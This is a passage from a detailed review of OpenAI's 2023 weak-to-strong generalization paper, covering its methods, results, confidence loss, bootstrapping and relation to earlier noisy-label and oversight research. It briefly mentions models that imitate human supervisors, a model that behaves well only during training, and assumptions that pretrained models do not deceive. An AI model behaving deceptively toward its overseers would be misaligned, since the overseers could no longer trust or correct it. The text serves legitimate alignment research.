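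The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. A model's activations can therefore contain more accurate information than its answers, although this evidence comes from a single model.

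However, any other property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair would satisfy the loss just as well as truth does. One such property is whether a typical person would believe the statement, and a probe that tracked it would bring back the human simulator problem. The loss also doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "yes", so the researchers reported whichever reading was more accurate on the test set.

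Burns argued for unsupervised methods in a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. He expected them to scale better than supervised ones, and he accepted methods that exploit the structure deep learning happens to produce, even without proof that they work in the worst case. The weak-to-strong experiment also relied on this structure without a worst-case guarantee, but it trained the model on labels. Even poor labels indicate which property the model should report, though the model can also learn to copy their errors.

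### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team that would try to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

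The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work. Aligning that first researcher required a training signal for tasks that people have trouble evaluating. OpenAI listed scalable oversight and generalization as two lines of work on this problem. Generalization here meant the study of how a model extends what it learns from tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot.

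The weak-to-strong paper belongs to the second line. It was the team's first paper, published on 14 December 2023, and Leike and Sutskever were among its authors. Burns and colleagues expected the first automated researcher to exceed people in some important respects, so ordinary human ratings would probably not be enough to align it. They assumed that it would be only moderately superhuman, with perhaps four orders of magnitude more effective computing power separating student from supervisor. They also assumed that a pretrained model would have no long-term goals and would therefore not be deceiving anyone. Like Cotra's projects, the experiments were not designed to detect a model that behaves well only during training.

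### The procedure

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, before OpenAI had turned any of them into assistants. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. "GPT-2-level" in the paper describes a model's ability, as GPT-2 itself was not in the series. For each task, they followed the same steps:

1. They split the labelled training data in half and fine-tuned a small model on the correct labels of the first half.
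2. The small model labelled the second half.
3. They fine-tuned a large model on the second half with the small model's labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to set the ceiling, and scored all three models on separate test data.

The split matters because a model does unusually well on examples it has trained on. If the small model had labelled its own training data, the labels would have contained too few of its typical errors. For the same reason, the researchers kept related examples, such as several questions about one passage, in the same half.

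The first family of tasks consisted of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The researchers turned every dataset into yes-or-no decisions. A multiple-choice science question, for instance, became several examples, each with one candidate answer for the model to accept or reject. They balanced the two classes, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The supervisor's labels were soft, giving a probability for each class. The researchers decided when to stop training by checking the student against weak labels in a validation set, which avoided the dependence on clean validation labels that Zhu and colleagues had found in COSINE and similar methods.

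In the chess task, a model read the moves of a game and had to write the best next move. The supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the test set had 5,000. The student's training label for each position was the supervisor's preferred move.

The third task was to train a reward model for ChatGPT. Given a conversation and two possible replies, the model had to predict which reply a person had preferred. The "correct" labels were human judgments. Burns and colleagues measured only how well the reward model predicted these judgments, and did not train an assistant with it.

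### How much of the gap the students recovered

Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of models and tasks, but the share of the performance gap they recovered (PGR) varied a great deal.

On the language datasets, the PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. Burns and colleagues wrote in summary that GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half of the gap, but elsewhere they put the median for their smallest supervisor and largest student at about 25%. Both figures seem to describe the same pair of models, because the researchers reported that each rose to nearly 80% when they added a term rewarding confident predictions. If so, the figures are hard to reconcile, and about 25% is the safer estimate of the PGR from plain fine-tuning for that pair.

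On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and exceeded 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on the language datasets. Training a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the previous one, reduced this decline.

The chess results also show that the PGR can hide harm from weak labels, because a student made worse by its supervisor's labels can still beat that supervisor. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, so the large models could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Some large students trained by very weak supervisors did worse than the same models had done before fine-tuning.

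Results were poorest in reward modeling, where the students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. Reward modeling was also the task closest to how OpenAI trained its assistants, and Burns and colleagues took the result as evidence that training on human ratings could scale poorly to superhuman models.

Training the student to continue the conversations in the data before it saw any weak labels, without telling it which replies people preferred, improved the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 10 to 20 percentage points. This extra training was meant to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model. Stopping when the student agreed best with the correct labels brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%. Nobody could do that in practice without the correct labels, but it showed that the student had been more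 accurate earlier in training.

#### What the student already knew

Burns and colleagues favoured elicitation as the explanation. They tested this on seven of the language datasets by giving the models written instructions, either alone or with five correctly labelled examples. Small models did badly, but on many of these tasks the largest, with five examples, came close to models fine-tuned on correct labels. This suggested that the knowledge these tasks required was easy to bring out in the largest models. Examples with weak labels worked less well than correctly labelled ones.

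In a second test, the researchers used probes, as in the 2022 work, but trained them on labels. On a subset of the language datasets, a probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct ones, accuracy was 78%, noticeably higher than that of the weakly trained model's own answers. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's activations, but the model did not always give those answers itself.

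### Had the models already seen the answers?

Burns and colleagues acknowledged two important differences between their experiment and the future problem, both of which could have made their results too optimistic. They called the first pretraining leakage. People wrote most of the text that language models train on, and it contains, at least indirectly, people's answers to many of the questions in the experiment. GPT-4's pretraining data very probably included questions similar to those in SciQ, one of the science datasets. A superhuman model might have developed its most important abilities without such examples, for instance through reinforcement learning, and those abilities could be harder to bring out.

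Burns and colleagues used ImageNet, a set of categorised photographs, to test whether weak labels can elicit knowledge that never appeared as answers in a model's original training data. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students used DINO models, which had learned to represent images without category labels. The researchers left those representations unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of them, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs. They tested the classifier on another 10,000.

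| Student | Supervisor's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) | Accuracy with correct labels (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |

The stronger ViT-B/8 model scored 7.6 points higher than its supervisor, out of a possible 18.3. It was the more accurate of the two students, but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was much higher.

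These students had been trained without category labels before the experiment, so memorized answers cannot account for the gain. This is a good reply to the narrowest version of the objection, but the test provides little evidence about knowledge that no person has. A model can learn a lot about what separates a dog from a truck just by comparing photographs, and people can easily tell the two apart. The test also doesn't show how much leakage contributed to the results on the language datasets, which involved different models and tasks.

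### Would a stronger model copy people more easily?

Burns and colleagues called the other difference imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from what people write. If developers train such a model on human labels, the easiest thing for it to learn may be how a person would label each example. It would then give human-level answers even if it could give better ones. Such a model is the human simulator described in the 2021 report, which Burns and colleagues cited. The students in the experiment had not learned to predict small language models in the same way, so copying their supervisors may have been unusually hard.

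The student models copied some of their supervisors' errors. On every task, ordinary students often agreed with their supervisors, in many cases more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students repeated some mistakes. But larger students repeated fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but it would be less so for human supervision if large models turn out to be better at predicting people than at predicting small models.

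Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, so the student could match the weak labels by repeating what it had read. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the term that rewards confidence, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%, though several tasks still showed a real gain. The test exaggerates the problem because real supervisors would not write their answers into the prompt. But a model that can predict its supervisor almost perfectly has nearly the same information as this student. The drop in PGR is the paper's best evidence that its main results may not carry over to human supervisors.

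One way to keep errors out of the training data is to label only what the supervisor is sure about, as in the vault example. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. Models trained only on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest, rated above 2000, they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language datasets, where all the labels were also correct, students usually became more accurate when the training data included harder examples. Large models often did well after training on easy examples alone, but correct labels on easy questions don't remove the need for supervision on hard ones.

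### The design compared with sandwiching

Burns and colleagues noted in one sentence of their review of earlier work that their setup "resembles" sandwiching, which they described as using weak and strong humans. The table shows how similar the two are.

| | Sandwiching | Weak-to-strong experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak party | People without the relevant expertise | A small model fine-tuned on correct labels |
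| Strong party | A model that could outperform those people | A larger pretrained model |
| Standard | A copy of the strong model trained by experts | A copy of the strong model trained on correct labels |
| Help for the weak party | Explanations, division of labour, better procedures | None |
| Expected source of improvement | Better supervision | Generalization beyond the supervision |
| People needed during the experiment | Yes | No |

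The two designs are most alike in how they measure success. In both, researchers train one copy of the strong model as well as they can, then measure how close a weakly supervised copy comes to it. The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues lacked this comparison, so in this respect the weak-to-strong experiment is closer to Cotra's proposal.

The setup also mostly follows Wentworth's rule that the experts must be absent from training. The correct labels affect the student only through the small model, which learned from them imperfectly. They did influence the choice of methods, however, because the researchers checked many students' answers against them during development. To limit this influence, the researchers left GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that work until the end.

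Cotra required a fuzzy task, and a task with an answer key is less likely to qualify. The chess puzzles have a definite best move, and the language datasets come with labels, which she would probably have counted as existing data that simply shows what people want. Reward modeling is the fuzziest of the three tasks, since no formula determines which of two replies a person will prefer, and weak supervision worked worst there. Burns and colleagues listed the difference between the language and reward-modeling results among their unanswered questions.

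The main difference between the designs is that the supervisor gets help in sandwiching but not in the basic weak-to-strong experiment. Burns and colleagues wrote that they wanted to generalize beyond human supervision rather than improve it, the same distinction OpenAI had made in July. They regarded the approaches as complementary, since better oversight could supply better labels and a student might then generalize beyond those labels. They also suggested using their setup to compare the two approaches.

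Cotra had written that a project without people probably didn't count. Burns and colleagues dropped this condition without discussing it, but they gave several reasons for preferring models as supervisors. Researchers can repeat the experiments quickly because they don't have to recruit or train participants. They can use any task with correct labels and any pair of models, including small and cheap ones. They can also vary the gap in capability between the two models to see how the results change with scale, which they couldn't do with human participants because they can't scale down a person's capability. Burns and colleagues released code along with the paper, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on superhuman AI alignment.

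Another reason the researchers replaced human supervisors with a much smaller model was that it let them study a very large gap in ability immediately. Most experiments on human supervision had used models weaker than the people supervising them, but a model far beyond human ability would reverse that relationship. The researchers compared the gap they were interested in to the one between a supervisor at a third-grade level and a student at a twelfth-grade level.

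A small model standing in for a human supervisor may make different mistakes than a person would, and the results may depend on which errors the supervisor makes and how easily the student can predict them. Burns and colleagues proposed checking this by having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results are similar.

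## What the 2023 paper took from semi-supervised and noisy-label learning

Burns and colleagues called their problem "a special type of weakly supervised learning" and expected many methods from related fields to apply to it. They tried about a dozen. An old technique for rewarding confident predictions produced the largest gain in the paper, while most of the others made no difference.

Burns and colleagues also explained how their problem differed from earlier ones. Most research on noisy labels deals with random errors. A small model's errors depend on the example, so a student can learn them, and the paper considered such errors much harder to overcome. It called them "instance-dependent", citing a 2013 survey by Benoît Frénay and Michel Verleysen, so the distinction was at least ten years old. Research on biased training data is closer to their problem, but it usually starts from a known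 bias, such as worse performance on a minority group, while a weak supervisor's bias is unknown.

The student in the 2023 paper also differs from most earlier ones, which were not much more capable than their teachers. Burns and colleagues named two partial exceptions, the born-again networks of Furlanello and colleagues and the Noisy Student method of Xie and colleagues, but those students started from random weights and had access to ground-truth labels. The 2023 student is already pretrained and trains without ground-truth labels.

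These claims hold for the papers that Burns and colleagues cited, but less well for COSINE, a 2020 method they did not cite. COSINE fine-tuned RoBERTa on labels from hand-written rules rather than from a model, but it already combined a pretrained student, errors the student could learn, and a training set with no ground-truth labels.

Burns and colleagues suggested that researchers could also treat the problem as semi-supervised learning, with easy examples that the supervisor labels reliably and hard ones that have no labels. In their own tests, they trained on the easy examples but did not use the hard ones as unlabelled data. They also had trouble deciding which questions were hard. In one test, they had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions and turned the results into ratings. The ratings matched human judgments of difficulty better in mathematics than on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended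 to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context can make them easier for a small model.

### The confidence loss

In ordinary training, the loss penalizes the student for disagreeing with its supervisor, even when the student is right. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the probability that the student gives to "yes", w the probability in the weak label, and s the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is:

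L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, s)

The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is smallest when the prediction equals the target. For a target y:

CE(f, y) = −y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f)

The target only multiplies the logarithms, so the two terms combine into a single cross-entropy with a mixed target:

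L = CE(f, (1 − α)w + αs)

Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, s is 1, and α is 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This loss pulls the student towards a fairly confident "yes", whereas training on the weak label alone would pull it towards "no".

Burns and colleagues raised the weight steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. At a weight of 0.75, if s is 1, a weak label of 0 still leaves the target at 0.75. For the largest students, the weight passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training, and from then on the target always falls on the same side of 0.5 as s, whatever the weak label.

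The weak labels keep some influence after that because the rounding cutoff is set by each batch of examples instead of being fixed at 0.5. In each batch, s is 1 for the half with the highest values of f and 0 for the rest. A weak label of 0 lowers an example's target from 1 to 0.75, and if that moves the example into the lower half of a later batch, its s changes to 0.

#### How it differs from the older losses

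Reed and colleagues used a mixed target of the same form in 2014, as Burns and colleagues acknowledged, but gave the labels much more weight. They used a label weight of 0.8 for handwritten digits, which would make the target in the example 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44, still on the supervisor's side of 0.5. Burns and colleagues gave the label a weight of only 0.25 for their largest students. There is better reason to rely on a pretrained model's own predictions than on those of a small network trained only on the noisy labels.

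The gradual increase in α also has a precedent. Reed and colleagues switched to the mixed target only after ordinary training, and they suggested varying the weight over time as future work.

*L2B* (2022) criticizes Reed's loss for applying one hand-picked weight to every example, which doesn't stop a model from fitting the wrong labels and can produce poor corrections. The 2023 loss changes the weight over time but not between examples, so the criticism applies to it too. *L2B* instead guides the training with a small validation set that must have trustworthy labels, which nobody could supply for a task that people cannot judge.

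Burns and colleagues also tried penalizing the entropy of the student's predictions directly, as Grandvalet and Bengio had done in 2004. This helped in early tests on probes, but it generally did worse than the loss with rounded predictions when they fine-tuned whole models. The hard version of Reed's loss had likewise beaten the soft one.

Rounding has most of its effect on predictions where the student is undecided, while the entropy penalty has little effect on them. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds, which the network computes before converting them into a probability, measures how strongly training pushes a prediction. At a probability of 0.6, the size of this slope is 0.40 for a rounded target of 1 and only 0.10 for the entropy penalty. At 0.9, the figures are 0.10 and 0.20.

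#### What the loss achieved

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, and on many datasets the student came close to its ceiling. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. The loss also failed to help, or did harm, in some cases where supervisor and student were close in size, and on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

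Students trained with the loss repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, as Burns and colleagues had hoped. In a few of the most successful cases, they agreed with the correct labels more often than with the weak labels they had trained on. The loss also reduced the copying that sets in late in training. When the gap was large, using correct labels instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 percentage points for ordinary students, but by only about 5 points for students trained with the loss.

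The loss is unlikely to have worked by luck, because it also worked with GPT-4 and on most of the 22 datasets, only eight of which Burns and colleagues had used to choose their settings. Luck was a concern because trying a dozen methods could turn up one that works by chance, particularly when the researchers check the results against correct answers.

#### The need for balanced classes

The rounding rule assumes that about half of the correct answers are "yes". Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so this was true on average. But they trained in batches of 32, and a random batch often contains 13 or 19 correct "yes" answers instead of 16. In such a batch, the rule rounds three examples to the wrong answer even if the student has ranked the whole batch perfectly.

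On an unbalanced dataset, the same rule would push many examples towards the wrong answer. If only 10% of the answers were "yes", a typical batch would contain about three of them, and the rule would push around 13 "no" examples towards "yes". Burns and colleagues wrote that the cutoff should then be based on the proportion of "yes" answers in the supervisor's predictions. The result would then also depend on the supervisor's estimate of how common each answer is, which may be wrong when the supervisor is weak.

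A balancing rule is useful because a student can otherwise eliminate its uncertainty by confidently giving every question the same answer. Balancing made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, though it helped significantly in a few cases. Burns and colleagues considered it practical only for tasks with few classes, which excludes writing code or answering open questions.

The researchers tried one alternative loss that doesn't compare examples within a batch. It multiplies the supervisor's probability for each class by the student's and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the supervisor gives "yes" 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, the products are 0.27 for "yes" and 0.07 for "no", so the target for "yes" is about 0.79. This loss beat ordinary training on both language tasks they tried but fell well short of the main loss. They thought it might be adaptable to tasks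 where a model generates text.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

The best chess results came from bootstrapping, the alignment research idea of first aligning a slightly superhuman model and then using it to help align a smarter one. Burns and colleagues credited two of Paul Christiano's posts, *Approval-directed bootstrapping* (2018) and *Capability amplification* (2019), and later writing by others. Christiano had already outlined such a cycle in slides from January 2017. Reed and colleagues used the same word for their loss but took it from Yarowsky's self-training.

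In the chess experiment, the smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled puzzles for a third, and so on. Each chain had two intermediate models between the original supervisor and the final student, and each model trained on a new set of 50,000 puzzles.

A made-up example shows why this can help. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and three larger models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on correct moves. If training the largest model directly from the supervisor recovers 5% of the gap, that model solves 23%. If training the three models in sequence recovers 40% of the gap at each step, they solve 28%, 41% and 56%. Real chains would probably gain less, because each intermediate supervisor is weaker than a model of its size trained on correct moves, which widens the gap to the next model.

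In the experiment, when the supervisor trained the student directly, accuracy levelled off as the gap between them grew, but with the chain it kept rising. The largest students gained the most. The chain used three times as many weakly labelled puzzles in total as direct training did, though no single model was trained on more than 50,000.

In early tests, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modeling. Burns and colleagues thought this made sense, because chess was the only task on which the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong student widened. On the other tasks, a large step recovered at least as big a share of the gap as a small one, so there was little to gain from splitting the gap into smaller steps.

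"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" took from Christiano the idea of moving to more capable models in small steps, but left out the part of his plan that kept the overseer more capable than the model it oversaw. In the chess chain, every supervisor works alone and is less capable than its student. A mistake that one student picks up can therefore pass to all the later models.

Machine-learning researchers had used gradual steps for domain adaptation, in which a model learns from labelled data of one kind, such as computer-generated images, and has to work on unlabelled data of another kind, such as photographs. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) described several methods from 2011 to 2013 that slowly change the training data from the first kind to the second. The chess chain uses gradual steps to bridge a difference in ability rather than a difference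 between datasets.

### Borrowed methods that didn't help

Burns and colleagues tried several techniques to limit the damage from wrong labels. One was generalized cross-entropy, a loss from 2018 that limits how much a label can change a model that confidently disagrees with it. It did no better than the ordinary loss. They also added random errors to the weak labels to make them harder to copy. The students copied the supervisor less, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

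Burns and colleagues filtered the training data, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped the student when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. The supervisors' confidence usually matched how often they were right, so miscalibration was not the cause. Filtering more likely stopped helping because it discards most of the data and leaves mainly easy examples. COSINE had used a confidence threshold with more success, but it filtered by the student's own confidence and updated its labels as the student improved.

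Other techniques try to preserve what a model learned in pretraining. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts fine-tuning to a small family of changes to the model's weights. Burns and colleagues varied the size of that family and found no improvement. They also found no clear benefit from training a simple classifier on the model's activations before fine-tuning the rest, averaging the model's weights over the course of training, or penalizing large weights more heavily.

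The failure of consistency training is more surprising, because a similar idea had worked on images in Noisy Student. Burns and colleagues had the student rephrase each question and added a penalty for answering the two versions differently. The penalty made no difference on the language datasets they tried. Rephrasing a question may change it too little to have the same effect as distorting a photograph.

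These tests were preliminary, and Burns and colleagues warned that some of the methods might do well with better tuning. They also noted that their students were already poor at copying their supervisors. Methods that prevent copying could matter more for a future model that can easily imitate its supervisor.

### How the type of error affects the student

Burns and colleagues tested whether students average out random errors and copy learnable ones, as the probabilities imply. In one experiment, they ran science questions from SciQ through a medium-sized model, saved its activations, and trained simple classifiers on them to serve as supervisors and students. The supervisors used only the first few numbers in each set of activations, while the students could use all of them. A student could therefore copy its supervisor perfectly by ignoring the rest. Students trained on the supervisors'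 labels were barely more accurate than the supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right.

For comparison, the researchers randomly flipped correct labels until their accuracy matched that of the supervisors. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, because it averaged out the random errors and kept the learnable ones.

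They then varied the errors on the language datasets while keeping the number of errors the same as a real supervisor's. They started from the correct labels and flipped those of:

- random examples
- the longest or the shortest questions
- the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the questions that the ceiling model answered correctly with most confidence

The PGR varied widely, even though all the label sets for a dataset were equally accurate. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students learned the errors quickly. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training. With a real supervisor's labels, they often improved at first and then began to learn its errors, as RoBERTa had done with hand-written rules in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues.

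In the most extreme test, every prompt stated the supervisor's opinion, and the PGR fell almost to zero. The confidence loss helped little there, probably because it reinforces the student's own predictions. If the student learns early in training to repeat the opinion in the prompt, the loss makes it more confident in doing so.

None of these tests used human errors. Burns and colleagues pointed out that it is trivial to choose errors a student model can overcome, and that researchers need to study the structure of human errors.

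### Earlier work by the same researchers

Yining Chen, a main author on the 2023 paper, had worked on the theory of self-training at Stanford. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that rely on a clue that stops being useful. For example, cows may stand on grass in nearly all the labelled photographs but anywhere in the new ones. Chen and colleagues proved, only for linear classifiers and clues with a particular statistical distribution, that self-training on the new data can teach a classifier to ignore such a clue, as long as the classifier is accurate enough to begin with. Roughly, an unrelated background makes the classifier's score less decisive for some cows, and training for confident predictions reduces the background's influence. They also showed that pseudo-labels and entropy minimization lead to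 the same solution in the cases they studied.

Chen also co-authored *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020), which gave a more general result for deep networks. It considered a student that has to match another model's labels while giving similar examples the same answer. The main assumption, called expansion, is that any small set of examples has a much larger set of similar examples around it. The paper also assumed that examples from different classes are rarely similar. Under these assumptions, the student becomes highly accurate. If a small group of examples has wrong labels, most of the similar examples around it have correct ones, and the student has to give the group the same answer as those examples. The argument fails if a supervisor gets a whole region wrong, because the examples there have no correctly labelled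 neighbours.

Burns and colleagues cited both papers as evidence that self-training can reduce a supervisor's bias. The theory fits their results only loosely. The consistency penalty that Wei and colleagues relied on did not help with rephrased questions, and the confidence loss worked without that penalty.

Pavel Izmailov, another of the main authors, had studied why students fail to copy their teachers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that a student's predictions often differ considerably from its teacher's, even when the student has enough capacity to match them exactly, and attributed this largely to difficulties in training. When the two had the same architecture, the student could even become more accurate because it failed to match the teacher. Burns and colleagues connected this to their own finding that larger students repeated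 fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

That resistance to copying may depend on the student seeing little data. Stanton and colleagues found that a small network learned to match its teacher on handwritten digits when it had enough examples. Burns and colleagues likewise expected that unlimited data would produce perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. They fine-tuned their students on limited data for one to five passes. A developer who collected far more weak labels might get a student that imitates its supervisor more closely.

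Later studies of distillation disagree on whether copying the teacher closely helps the student. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports larger gains for students that match their teachers more closely, especially on small datasets. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the two for language models. Neither result applies directly to weak-to-strong experiments, because developers normally choose a distillation teacher worth copying, while a student that perfectly copies a weak supervisor does no better than the supervisor.

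Izmailov also co-wrote a 2023 paper with Polina Kirichenko and Andrew Gordon Wilson on models that learn from misleading clues. They found that these models can give very biased answers even when their activations represent the right concept well. Burns and colleagues called this closely related to their own result that fine-tuning on weak labels makes the correct answers easier for a probe to extract. Izmailov was also the first author of a 2018 paper on weight averaging, but that method brought no improvement.

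### A precedent for the PGR

Ganin and Lempitsky calculated the same kind of score nine years before Burns and colleagues defined the PGR. Their method trains a network to classify labelled images while making its internal features look the same for those images and for unlabelled images from a new source. They compared it with a network trained only on the labelled images and one trained on the new images with their correct labels, and reported how much of the accuracy gap between those two networks their method covered.

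In one experiment, the labelled data were ordinary handwritten digits, and the new data were digits blended into colour photographs. The network trained only on ordinary digits classified 57.49% of the new images correctly, and the one trained on the new images with correct labels reached 98.91%. Ganin and Lempitsky's method reached 81.49%:

(81.49 − 57.49) / (98.91 − 57.49) = 0.579

This is the formula for performance gap recovered (PGR) with a different lower reference point. The 2014 paper reported 57.9% in this experiment and between 29.3% and 66.1% in three others. The 66.1% came from the experiment with the smallest gap, where the method improved accuracy by less than four percentage points, so even in 2014 the score did not show how large the gap was.

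In Ganin and Lempitsky's experiments, the lower reference point is a version of the same model without the adaptation, and it doesn't supervise anything. The score therefore measures how well a method makes up for a change in the data. In the performance gap recovered (PGR), the lower reference point is the weak supervisor, which also supplies the training labels. Burns and colleagues did not cite Ganin and Lempitsky, and the formula is simple enough that they may well have arrived at it independently.

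The table lists the earliest source found for each component. Someone may have used it before.

| Component | Earliest source found | What Burns and colleagues changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a model's labels | Scudder, 1965 | A small model labels examples for a much larger pretrained one |
| Rewarding confident predictions | Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004 | They rounded the student's predictions and applied the reward to examples that already had weak labels |
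| Mixing the label with the model's own prediction | Reed and colleagues, 2014 | They gave more weight to the prediction, increased it during training, and rounded half of each batch to "yes" |
| Supervision in small steps | Christiano, 2017 | Each supervisor is weaker than its student and gets no help |
| Errors that depend on the example | Frénay and Verleysen's survey, 2013 | They compared several types of error at the same error rate |
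| Students that fail to match their teachers | Furlanello and colleagues, 2018 | They measured how often students of different sizes repeat a weaker supervisor's mistakes |
| Good representations behind biased answers | Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2023 | The bias comes from a weak model's labels |
| Share of the gap covered | Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014 | The lower reference point is the weak supervisor |

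## Whether the experimental design was the new contribution

Most parts of the 2023 paper have older versions. Saying that the experimental design was its main novelty is more modest than saying that only the design was new, since the paper could still contain new findings and methods that mattered less. The stronger claim would be refuted by a single new finding, or by an earlier experiment with the same parts in the same roles.

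The strong claim could face two objections. The finding may also have been new, because nobody had shown that GPT-4 could outperform a GPT-2-level supervisor after training only on that supervisor's labels. The design may also have been old. Cotra had proposed comparing a weakly supervised model with an expert-trained copy, and the COSINE researchers had fine-tuned a language model on faulty labels and compared it with one trained on correct labels. If both objections are right, only the finding was new, which is the opposite of the strong claim.

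### Was the effect already known?

Theorists who tried to explain the effect in 2024 disagreed about how new it was. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) called the OpenAI result somewhat surprising. They traced the general idea of turning a weak learner into a strong one to boosting, a 1990s method that trains a series of poor classifiers, each concentrating on the examples the earlier ones got wrong, and combines them. But boosting needs correct labels to identify those examples.

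Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, applied the new term "weak-to-strong generalization" to something that researchers in weak supervision had long relied on. They count training a pretrained model on crude hand-written rules as a special case. They also describe a trend of training one language model on another's answers, in which the student often outperforms its teacher, even when the teacher is less powerful. They cite ten works for this trend, one of which is the OpenAI paper.

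Lang and colleagues are right that it wasn't new to find that a pretrained model can be more accurate than its labels. Zhu and colleagues had already measured this with RoBERTa in "Weaker Than You Think". But Burns and colleagues also found how the effect changes with the gap between supervisor and student, and that it differs between language tasks, chess and reward modeling. This part of the finding depended on the experimental design, which included a series of similar models that differ mainly in size. Nobody could have learned it from hand-written rules, because rules don't come in a range of sizes.

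### Why disagreement can be a gain

Charikar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student must improve on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. For tasks where the answer is a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

The student's and the supervisor's errors are the average squared differences between their predictions and the truth. The disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's predictions after training. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

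The proof is geometric. Each possible set of predictions is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. The predictions the student can learn to make form a region. Training on the supervisor's labels takes the student to the point in this region closest to the supervisor. The truth is also in the region.

The supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle. The angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student would not yet be at the closest point. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth equals the sum of the other two squared distances if the angle is 90 degrees, and it is larger if the angle is wider. In the example, 0.20 is therefore at least 0.08 plus the student's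 error.

The argument requires the region to be convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Otherwise the short step towards the truth might lead outside. The region is convex if researchers train only the network's last linear layer, but generally not if they fine-tune the whole model, as Burns and colleagues did. The basic theorem also assumes that the student can represent the truth exactly and that training finds the closest point, which takes unlimited data. Charikar and colleagues relaxed these two assumptions by adding error terms that shrink as the region gets closer to the truth and as the number of weak labels grows.

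*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification with the usual cross-entropy loss. It also weakened the convexity requirement by using mixtures of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows.

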